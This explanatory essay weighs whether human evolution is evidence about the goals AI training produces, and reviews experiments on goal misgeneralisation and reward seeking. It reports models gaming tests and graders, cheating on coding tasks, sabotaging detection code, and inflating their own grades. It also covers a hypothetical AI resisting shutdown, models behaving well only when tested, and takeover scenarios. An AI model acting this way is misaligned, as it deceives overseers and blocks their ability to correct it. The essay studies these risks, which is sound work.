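Here x is the share of its resources that the AI spends on people, and w is the weight it gives them. Each extra unit spent on either goal adds less than the one before, so the best choice is x = w. An AI that gave people a weight of one in a million would spend a millionth of its resources on them, and a millionth of the sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if every unit added the same value, so that value = w · x + (1 − w) · (1 − x), the AI would spend everything on the goal with the greater weight, and people would get nothing. Nobody knows which formula, if either, would describe a real AI.

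The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the more hopeful possibility in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only about a billionth to a trillionth, so even a slight wish to keep people alive could outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions, mainly because AIs might kill people while seizing power or fighting one another.

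In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies to people who think an AI would leave Earth alone because Earth receives so little of the sun's light. He points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and that Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford to. This is a good reply to them, but Christiano's argument also assumes that the AI cares about humans at least slightly.

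Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he worries that it would replace us with a version it liked better, much as people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, lists ways in which an AI might misunderstand a wish for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. These examples show that slight caring could go badly wrong, but they don't establish how often that would happen.

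*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome in between, in which AIs keep humanity alive on a small share of the available resources. They would only need to care about us roughly as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we probably wouldn't want to let die out. By Soares's standard this would still be a terrible loss, because he is mainly concerned with how wonderful the whole universe could be. A commenter on his essay replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares's strong claim is fairly convincing if we compare the future with the best possible one, but much less certain if a good future means eight billion people living safely and comfortably on Earth while machines use the other planets.

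## Does a mind with its own goals outrun the process that made it?

Natural selection is still acting on people. If people who want more children have more, and their children inherit some of that desire, human desires will drift back towards what selection favours. But this takes many generations, and people can change how they live within a single generation. As long as a mind changes its behaviour faster than the process that made it can correct its goals, the mind's goals determine what happens.

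### Culture against genes

South Korean women were having about six children each in 1960, but by 1983 fertility had fallen below replacement level. Over roughly the same period, the share of married women using contraception rose from about one in ten to about three in four. Korea's decline was unusually quick, but according to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, fertility normally falls from between five and seven children per woman to below replacement within one or two generations. By comparison, selection took about fifty generations to spread the wolves' long legs.

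Iceland has some of the best evidence of how fast human genes are changing now, because its family records are almost complete for people born after 1910. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, gave each person a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of 620,000 genetic markers, weighted by how strongly each correlated with education in samples from outside Iceland. The score is a weak predictor, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in Icelanders' education.

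Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, when the average was 2.84. For men the difference was 0.054. Nearly all of it came from very early births, and the link disappears if one leaves out children whose mothers were 21 or younger, or whose fathers were 22 or younger. A mother passes on half of her genes, so the women's contribution to the change in the average score is:

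(−0.084 / 2) / 2.84 ≈ −0.015 standard deviations per generation

Adding the men's contribution, and allowing for the fact that high scorers also have their children later, Kong and colleagues get a decline of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. They checked this by comparing people born in different years. Among those born since 1940 the average score fell by 0.012 per decade, which agrees within the margin of error. (Among older people the fall looks steeper, but high scorers live longer, so they made up too many of the elderly people who gave samples.)

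At 0.01 standard deviations per decade, the average score would take a thousand years to move by one standard deviation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education. Kong and colleagues think the full influence could be changing two or three times as fast, but even then a change of one standard deviation would take more than three centuries. Meanwhile, Icelanders were staying in education far longer than their grandparents had, because culture was raising education much faster than selection was lowering it.

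The score also reflects family circumstances. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* reports that the link between a child's score and achievement at 16 shrank by about a third once researchers allowed for the parents' scores. So the Icelandic figures are better evidence of how fast gene variants are becoming rarer than of how this affects schooling. They also provide little evidence about the desire for children. To find out whether selection could reverse the fall in fertility, we need to know how strongly family size runs in families.

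### Is selection beaten or only delayed?

United Nations forecasts assume that fertility in countries where it has already fallen will settle around a long-run average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replaced that assumption with an equation that breeders use:

change in fertility per generation = h<sup>2</sup> × (θ − f)

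- f is the average number of children per woman.
- θ is the average family size from the children's point of view.
- h<sup>2</sup> is the *heritability* of fertility, the share of the variation in family size that genetic differences account for.

θ is larger than f because big families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two, but the four children come from families averaging 2.5. With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, θ is always exactly one more than f. They take h<sup>2</sup> to be 0.3, so selection adds 0.3 children per woman in each generation.

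Including heritability raises the model's middle forecast for world fertility in 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the forecast for world population in 2100 from 11.3 to 12.4 billion.

Selection is still slow compared with the Korean decline. Korean fertility fell by four children per woman in 23 years, and selection at the model's rate would have added less than a quarter of a child in that time. If Korea started from its 2024 rate of 0.75 and culture stopped changing, the model implies that fertility would pass replacement after five generations, or about 150 years. The generation that reached replacement would be about a twelfth the size of today's.

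Contraception may have allowed selection to act more strongly on people's desire for children. Collins and Page cite a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility, the share of its variation explained by genetic differences, rose from near zero before fertility declined to between 0.4 and 0.5 during the decline. When couples can choose how many children to have, a strong desire for children has much more effect on family size. If that desire is partly inherited, selection can now strengthen it.

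But there are good reasons to doubt the forecast. Since θ always exceeds f in the model, selection pushes fertility up, and in countries where fertility has already fallen, only random fluctuation can lower it further. Yet Sweden's rate fell from almost 2 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024, a period in which the model would have predicted a rise of about 0.14. Collins and Page accept that cultural change could make the recovery faster or slower. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Robin Hanson notes that world fertility levels off near replacement in their model, while other researchers warn that, without heritability, it could fall much further.

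The figure of 0.3 is also uncertain. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, which would halve the speed of recovery. *The Biodemography of Fertility* points out that heritability is specific to a population and its environment, so genes associated with large families today may not be in fifty years. Even if children copied their parents' family size perfectly, the population would keep shrinking unless some group averaged more than 2.1 children per woman and most of those children stayed in the group.

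Selection is therefore probably only delayed, provided that people keep differing in fertility for inherited reasons and don't die out first. A delay of several centuries is short by evolutionary standards, but industrial technology is itself only a few centuries old. In that time, people might start choosing their children's genes or build machines that replace humans. Either way, people pursuing their current goals would have changed how the next generation comes about before selection could change those goals.

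### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares expects the makers of AI to face a similar problem over a much shorter period. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that a system's capabilities generalise further than the goals its makers instil alongside them. He thinks some AI will eventually become good at fields far from anything in its training, such as bioengineering, much as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicts that its good behaviour will not carry over in the same way, and calls this scenario the sharp left turn.

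Soares argues that good thinking is much the same whatever one is thinking about. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons, and a false belief leads to failed predictions in any of them, so training keeps making a system's reasoning more accurate. But accurate reasoning is equally useful for almost any goal, so nothing similar steers the system towards the goal its makers intended. Soares observes that clever people want more accurate beliefs, but don't want to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as inclusive fitness requires.

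Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI follows instructions in English, lets its operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that controlling AI is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable, works out that it can achieve very little once it is switched off, and starts to resist. It keeps the reasoning ability it gained in training but loses its trained acceptance of being switched off.

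Soares means a system general enough to be dangerous, which it could become without rewriting its own code. People outdid the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He admits that he is mostly stating his view rather than arguing for it, and that sceptics may see nothing to change their minds until it is too late. On his account, an AI's good behaviour today is not much evidence either way.

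### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope accepts that human abilities shot up but thinks the cause was peculiar to evolution. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An animal learns a great deal during its life and loses it all when it dies. Its offspring get its genes, which selection changes only slightly in each generation.
2. Brains learn far faster than selection does. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn outlives them, Pope's estimate of 1.2 billion brain updates per generation leaves 120,000 that last, while selection makes one.
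3. Culture let people pass on what they had learned. Knowledge began to build up, and human abilities grew enormously with little change to the brain.
4. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep what the system learns.
5. So there is no comparable store of wasted learning for an AI to tap, and the human jump is no reason to expect a similar one in AI.

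One objection to the fourth step is that developers often train a new model from scratch, which seems to throw away the work that went into the last one. Pope answers that developers train each leading model with much more computing power than its predecessor. If each used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering their work would not help much.

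Pope concludes that a developer could repeat what happened in human evolution only by doing something very foolish. The developer would have to build an inner learner whose training signal left out human aims, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks AI progress could still speed up suddenly in other ways, if AI helps with AI research or collects its own training data. But he expects these speed-ups to be less abrupt than the human one, and developers can experiment with them beforehand.

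Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks this account of culture leaves out too much. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that passing ideas on is only part of what makes knowledge grow. People also have to tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models could not yet do this to any significant degree, because they had no good way to judge their own ideas and keep the results permanently. If he was right, AI still had a bottleneck to remove, though it differs from the one Pope describes.

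### Mowshowitz's response

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that Pope's conditions are much stricter than necessary. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone builds the inner learner deliberately. He adds that it doesn't need billions of times more optimisation, as long as it is better at the things that matter, and that it doesn't have to be unsupervised, because supervision that is too weak will also fail.

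Human culture is a good example of weak supervision by natural selection. Selection has always acted on culture. For example, Mowshowitz points out that monastic religious groups limited their own size. He thinks selection was a better check when culture changed slowly, and that many more people now belong to cultures that are very bad for reproduction.

He also thinks the kinds of speed-up Pope allows for closely parallel culture. AIs that help to train better AIs are much like people working out how to teach one another, and AIs that produce training data are like parents deciding what their children should learn. Pope expects a smaller jump from these than culture gave humans. Mowshowitz replies that a change lasting a few years would be sharp enough, since farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries.

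In his most general argument, he imagines a history in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress to reach its present level, and most people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. It would be strange not to find that at least a little reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must be at least a little worrying.

This is correct as a point about probability, but how worried we should be depends on how confident we are in Pope's explanation. If we know that a plane crashed because of ice on its wings, we learn little from the crash about the safety of flights in the tropics, but we learn more if ice is only our best guess. Pope's explanation is plausible, but young chimpanzees also learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and nobody has established why culture took off only in humans.

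Soares's argument requires that an AI's abilities will at some point grow faster than people can check its goals, and that nothing about this growth will correct those goals. Human history supports the second premise much better than the first, since people have learned a vast amount of science without coming to want genetic fitness. Pope argues mainly against the first. His argument works only if the human jump in ability had the cause he describes and AI development contains nothing similar. Even if he is right about both, he has removed one reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities, and one could still happen for other reasons.

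Mowshowitz needs to assume only some similarity between human culture and AIs that improve other AIs. This premise is much easier to defend, but it supports only the conclusion that evolution provides some evidence about AI.

Other writers argue the reverse of Soares's claim, that goals may generalise further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes this view to both Pope and Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one, and an AI that had learned this preference could apply it to plans no human had thought of. Byrnes agrees that this would work if the AI held the preference robustly. But he worries that an AI that keeps making discoveries will also keep changing its options and the concepts it thinks in, and that a preference it learned earlier may not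 survive these changes.

### When can a maker still correct a mind?

Byrnes illustrates the problem by imagining a designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar and tested them in Africa, where they behaved as she had hoped. Then she left them alone until 2025, when she returned to find ice cream, video games and the contraceptive pill. Unlike natural selection, Ev is intelligent and has a goal, but neither helped her while she was away.

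The makers of AI can check far more often than Ev did, but how often they need to check depends on how fast the system works. A weekly review may be enough for a system that takes months to do anything serious, but useless for one that can do it in an afternoon. Unlike selection, developers can also pause the system. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than its operators gains nothing from its speed while it is switched off. Developers lose this advantage if the machine has copied itself to computers they don't control, or if so many people depend on it that nobody is willing to stop it.

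Pausing also requires somebody to notice that something is wrong. Selection cannot respond to a desire until that desire affects how many descendants people leave. Developers can watch what a system does in tests, and can sometimes learn from its internal workings. But a test can cover only the options that a system has at the time. Watching people in the Pleistocene would not have shown how they would use the pill. Byrnes similarly says that he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has very little idea what humanity will eventually do. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well in a test because it realised it was being tested.

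Even a maker who notices the problem may be unable to change the mind's goals. Natural selection can't alter the desires of anyone already alive. People now have some ability to change their own, since drugs such as Ozempic can reduce appetite within weeks. Developers have even more direct access to a neural network, because they can change any number in it at any time. But unless they know which numbers to change, they have to reward better behaviour and hope that the goal changes too, which it might not, as in the maze with red doors.

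## Is training an AI enough like evolution for the lesson to carry over?

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. The model starts as a network of billions of random numbers, called *weights*, which determine what it outputs. In the first stage, it has to predict the next word (or part of a word) throughout an enormous collection of text. If it gives the right word a probability of p, its error is log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 60% after "The capital of France is", an error of 0.74 bits. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights at once:

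new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is the change in error per unit of change in that weight. After the adjustment, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 70%, which would reduce the error to 0.51 bits. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and gets a reward if a checking program accepts its answer. It also gets rewards for replies that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. Gradient descent then makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely.

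Nothing reproduces or dies when an AI is trained, so whether people's indifference to reproductive fitness is a warning about AI training depends partly on which part of training corresponds to natural selection.

### Two ways to match evolution with training

The usual comparison, which Hubinger and colleagues use in their account of inner optimisers, pairs natural selection with gradient descent, because selection repeatedly changes the genome according to results and gradient descent does the same to the weights. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes instead proposes pairing selection with the researchers who design the training.

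| In evolution | Usual pairing | Byrnes's pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The researchers |
| The genome | The network's weights | The code for training the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Anything the model learns in use | Training |
| An adult human | The model at work | The trained model |

The usual analogy compares a model that pursues something other than its training criterion to a couple using contraception. Byrnes's analogy would instead compare evolution to researchers who wrote some code, chose a few simple rewards, and expected the right goal to emerge whatever the network went on to learn. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that nobody is trying to control an AI through its architecture and settings alone.

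Byrnes's main argument is that people have written the successful learning algorithms themselves because automated search is poorly suited to the job. Automated search is good at producing very complicated programs that take little computing power to run, such as one that recognises lorries in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, uses a few general principles, and one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of candidates would take far too much computing time. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings likewise studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines for generations.

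He wrote this when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and later models fit his pairing less well. People did write the learning algorithm, as he expected, but gradient descent produced the models' ways of reasoning, and the models can now do demanding work with their weights fixed. On the other hand, a language model's weights hold a great deal of what an educated adult knows, such as the capital of France, and a genome holds no such facts. In this respect the weights are more like an adult brain than like DNA. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *natural selection vs gradient descent*, adds that evolution might become the better comparison if future systems learn how to learn during training.

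Byrnes expects it to be very difficult to give a machine the right goals under either pairing, and he doesn't claim that his own makes AI safe.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first pairing in their 2025 book. They imagine two aliens watching apes on the savannah and trying to guess what the apes' descendants will want. The aliens might foresee a taste for energy-rich food, but probably not sucralose, a sweetener that people invented to get the taste without the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the link between an AI's training and its goals will be just as complicated and hard to predict. They also think that almost any unintended goal in a superintelligent machine would be fatal to us. These two views lead to the book's central claim, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, that if anyone builds such a machine with anything like current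 methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

An obvious reply is that evolution also produced kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this depended on accidents of primate history. Apes living in groups needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of the others. They came to feel some of what they were modelling, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain or body, so it has to learn about people as things unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups. These aliens might have evolved a rule for treating relatives according to how much ancestry they shared, without any feeling of kinship that could extend to strangers.

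They admit that their history of empathy is a guess, but evolution certainly doesn't have to produce kindness. Lions routinely kill other lions' cubs to make room for their own. The implications for a model that has learned from human writing are less clear, because predicting what people will write requires learning a lot about their feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that you don't have to be drunk to predict what a drunk will say. They are right, but that doesn't settle whether a model that can imitate kind people will also come to care about anyone.

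The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the comparison with evolution is a good way to explain that training doesn't automatically produce the intended behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but a bad guide to how hard the problem is. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he repeats his estimate that the existential risk from AI is between 1% and 10%. MacAskill and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agree that a trained system's goals can go wrong. They disagree about how likely this is and how much people can do about it, and the differences between training and selection matter a great deal to both questions.

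### What the differences change

Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. In a network with a billion weights, a small random change typically has about 1/32,000 of the effect of an equally large change in the best direction, and half of all random changes make the network worse. Even the best of a million random changes would have only about 1/6,500 of the effect of that ideal change. Jacob Buckman nevertheless argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that the two processes are closely related. Under certain assumptions, selection on average moves traits in the direction that raises fitness, and calculating that direction is just a far more efficient way to follow it.

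This efficiency helps developers remove any fault that lowers a model's reward. But when two goals earn the same reward, as in the maze with red doors, it doesn't help developers choose between them, because the slope doesn't push the model towards either.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, also take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the genome's 750 megabytes. Genes have to grow a brain with over 10,000 times more connections than the genome has bits, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Training could therefore, in principle, store a complicated goal that no genome could encode.

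In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a gloomier lesson from the difference in size between genomes and neural networks. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A handful of genes can't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way for evolution to make an ape look like a good friend was to make it one. A large network has room for a vast number of separate ways to seem friendly, so actual friendliness is less necessary.

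This is plausible, but they grant that gradient descent also leans towards simple solutions, though less strongly. And if a model's friendliness were a collection of separate habits, it would tend to fail in situations where training had supplied no habit. The model might then behave erratically, which is bad but different from skilfully pursuing a rival goal.

Nobody chose the criterion for natural selection, whereas developers decide what to reward, look at the results and change the rewards. For this reason, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding dogs from wolves. Over some ten thousand years, dogs have acquired a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the breeds that do were selected for aggression. Paul Christiano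 made a similar comparison in 2022, when he thought it quite plausible that humans bred for friendliness would stay friendly across the range of behaviour we now see.

Dogs are an encouraging example, but they are much less clever than their breeders. The breeding essay includes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who love and play with them more than people could.

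Choosing the criterion also creates a problem that natural selection didn't have. Natural selection depends on actual descendants, so an animal gains nothing by appearing to have them. But an AI can earn a reward by making unfinished work look finished to whoever checks it. Developers can also reward the wrong thing by accident. Some chatbots agree with the delusions of users in distress, which the breeding essay attributes to training that also rewards them for being enjoyable to talk to.

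Our ancestors' brains had no concept of fitness for selection to attach motivation to. A language model has already learned concepts such as honesty and human welfare from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could attach its motivation to one of those. This is the most hopeful of the differences, but having the concept isn't enough on its own. Our ancestors could see and count their grandchildren, and an overriding wish for more of them would have been quite close to a wish for fitness, yet selection gave people only a mild version of that wish.

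That may be because genes can't easily connect motivation to a learned concept, whereas gradient descent can change the weights that represent it. But a con artist understands honesty without valuing it, and would do well in training that rewarded answers for sounding honest.

Selection can also change the whole structure of a brain, while gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a design that programmers have fixed. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four sequential operations, so it takes at most about 500 steps to produce each word. A hidden planner that needed more steps couldn't run inside a single prediction. This limit is less reassuring for newer models that write out long chains of reasoning, because they can continue the computation from what they have written.

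### Human rewards and human values

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks that how each person comes to value things is a better guide to AI than evolution is. Genes build circuits that make some experiences rewarding, such as sweet food or company. During a person's life, the brain learns from these rewards and by constantly predicting what it will see and hear. This combination resembles the two stages of training a language model. In this comparison, the reward circuitry is the outer process and the person's values are the result.

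If the comparison holds, an AI will probably not want reward for its own sake. Neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly, but they don't wire themselves up for constant stimulation. An AI would instead come to value things that accompanied reward in training, and some of those values might survive large changes in the rewards. Turner gives the example of blind people, who miss every reward that depends on sight yet seem to care about others as much as anyone does.

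But blind people still learn from voices, touch and company, so the example shows only that concern for others can survive the loss of one source of reward among many. Everyone we can observe also has a human brain, and a network might learn different values from similar rewards.

The comparison also doesn't imply that the values will be good, since human brains can find bullying and cheating rewarding too. Developers have an advantage over parents because they can choose the rewards, while parents can't change which experiences a child's brain finds rewarding. Turner's comparison therefore gives developers more reason for hope than the comparison with evolution does, provided they choose the rewards well.

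### The argument without evolution

The main reason to worry about an AI's goals doesn't need biology at all. As in the red-door maze, very different networks can do equally well on the examples used in training. Suppose the examples are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the correct output is always the number itself. Both of these rules have zero error:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

When x is 10, f gives 10 and g gives 730. Both rules would still score perfectly after any amount of further training on 0, 1 and 2. Similarly, if a company rewards a model for truthful answers to questions whose answers the company knows, the model might become truthful in general or only when someone can check.

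A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people can't tell from a network's low error how it achieves that result, so they can't confidently infer how it will behave in new conditions without studying it further. The commenter calls this the abstract argument and treats evolution as one piece of evidence for it.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce the unintended rule. Most people would guess f because it is simpler, and gradient descent also finds some rules more easily than others. If the rules it finds most easily are usually the ones developers want, low training error is better evidence that a model has learned the intended rule than the abstract argument implies.

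### What the human case adds

The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that once we have accepted the abstract argument, the fact that people care about things besides their genes gives us no further reason for concern. He thought it would be more worrying if people cared only about spreading their genes.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, and would have been reassured if most people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness. The two seem to have different dangers in mind. If minds always adopted the criterion that shaped them, developers would get whatever they rewarded. That would be excellent if they knew how to reward exactly the right thing. But if the best they could do was to reward users' approval, they would get a mind that cared only about approval.

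Garfinkel prefers to look at how particular human desires turned out. People who attacked others at random often got killed or driven out, so selection usually discouraged violence, though it sometimes rewarded it. On high estimates, there was about one killing for every four of our ancestors. Most people today find it very hard to kill anyone. But a small minority feel little reluctance, and in others a strong enough incentive can overcome it. Reluctance also weakens with methods our ancestors didn't have, such as drone strikes. Garfinkel gives human evolution a B minus as evidence about whether we could train AIs not to kill by rewarding peaceful behaviour.

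Even the critics of the analogy accept that the human case proves a gap between goal and criterion is possible. Whether it also makes such a gap more probable in AI depends on what one believed beforehand. Take someone who has no idea how often minds adopt their criterion, and who treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Before considering humans, they should give a new mind a 1/2 chance of having some other goal. After counting humans as one such case, they should raise this to 2/3. If they think there is only one chance in five that training is similar enough to selection for the human case to count, the probability becomes:

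0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/2 ≈ 53%

Someone who already put the probability at 90% because of the abstract argument might move only to 91%. These are probabilities of a different goal, which need not be harmful.

The human case was more useful when there were no capable AI systems to study. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on it now to estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million. Direct reports from the war are far better evidence, even if unreliable. Experiments on trained models are also direct evidence, but only about models that already exist. Researchers still have to extrapolate to much more capable systems, and humans are the only known minds to have gained so much power over the world after the process that shaped them was mostly complete.

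## What do trained AI systems show about the goals that training produces?

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it when its programs pass a set of tests. The model could end up with any of three goals, all of which would have earned the same rewards. The first is to write programs that work, as the company intended. The second is to get high marks from its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work, which would make the training criterion itself the goal. The third is a proxy, such as making tests pass whether or not the grader scores them.

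Researchers can only tell these goals apart in situations where the goals lead to different actions. If a test contradicts the instructions, a model whose goal is to write working programs will point out the mistake, while a model whose goal is to get high marks or pass tests will force the test to pass. If the model then learns that the grader ignores that test, it will stop forcing the test to pass if its goal is high marks, but continue if its goal is passing tests.

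### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this question used a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied a lot, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

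When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, so a badly chosen reward can't explain the result.

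An agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have been heading for the wall instead of simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of one trained system had therefore learned different proxies, which makes it hard to say that the system had a single goal.

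In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, much like the imagined program that preferred red things to doors. In a third game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents sought out more than they could use.

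A little variety in training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to go for coins wherever they were. But a maze-running agent in Langosco's experiments kept relying on the cheese's location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. Designers also have to think of the right thing to vary, which is much harder for a chatbot than for a game with one coin.

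These experiments are better evidence about proxies than about goals in the full sense, meaning outcomes that a mind represents. An agent can run right without representing the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they haven't demonstrated an inner optimiser.

### Cheating on tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. METR (2026) was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted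 cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

The model did things its testers didn't want, but we can't tell why from the cheating rate. A model would cheat if its goal was high marks, but also if it had picked up cheating as a habit because it worked in training. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats, and its tests mainly measured ability.

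*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a simple way that training can teach a model to inflate its own grades. The model answers a question, grades its answer from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. An answer that deserves 0.7 earns 1 if the model grades it 1, so training favours giving full marks to any answer, even nonsense. The models in the experiments did inflate their grades. But this doesn't show that they wanted reward, because gradient descent makes rewarded outputs more likely whether or not a model has any concept of reward.

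### What else changes when a model learns to cheat?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had given a model documents about ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

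Nobody had rewarded the model for sabotage. A plausible explanation is that it had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so rewarding it for cheating made it behave more like such a person. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but it misbehaved much less in other ways. The meaning that a model attaches to an action can therefore affect what rewarding that action teaches it. However, Anthropic found in related work that it was hard to predict which instructions of this kind would work best, and that longer training sometimes weakened their effect.

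Learning to cheat doesn't always have such wide effects. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Training raised its rate of cheating from 3% to 38% on coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. But severe misbehaviour in unrelated conversations stayed near zero. The two studies used different models and training, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

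### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test of whether models seek high marks is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

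The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and had no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

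The later model broke its promise less often in the right-hand column than in the left, whereas a model that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership would have broken it more often there. The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The later model nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it wasn't simply dishonest.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with choices that hardly matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Its preferences between users, leadership and European law changed much less. They also tried the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly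 identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

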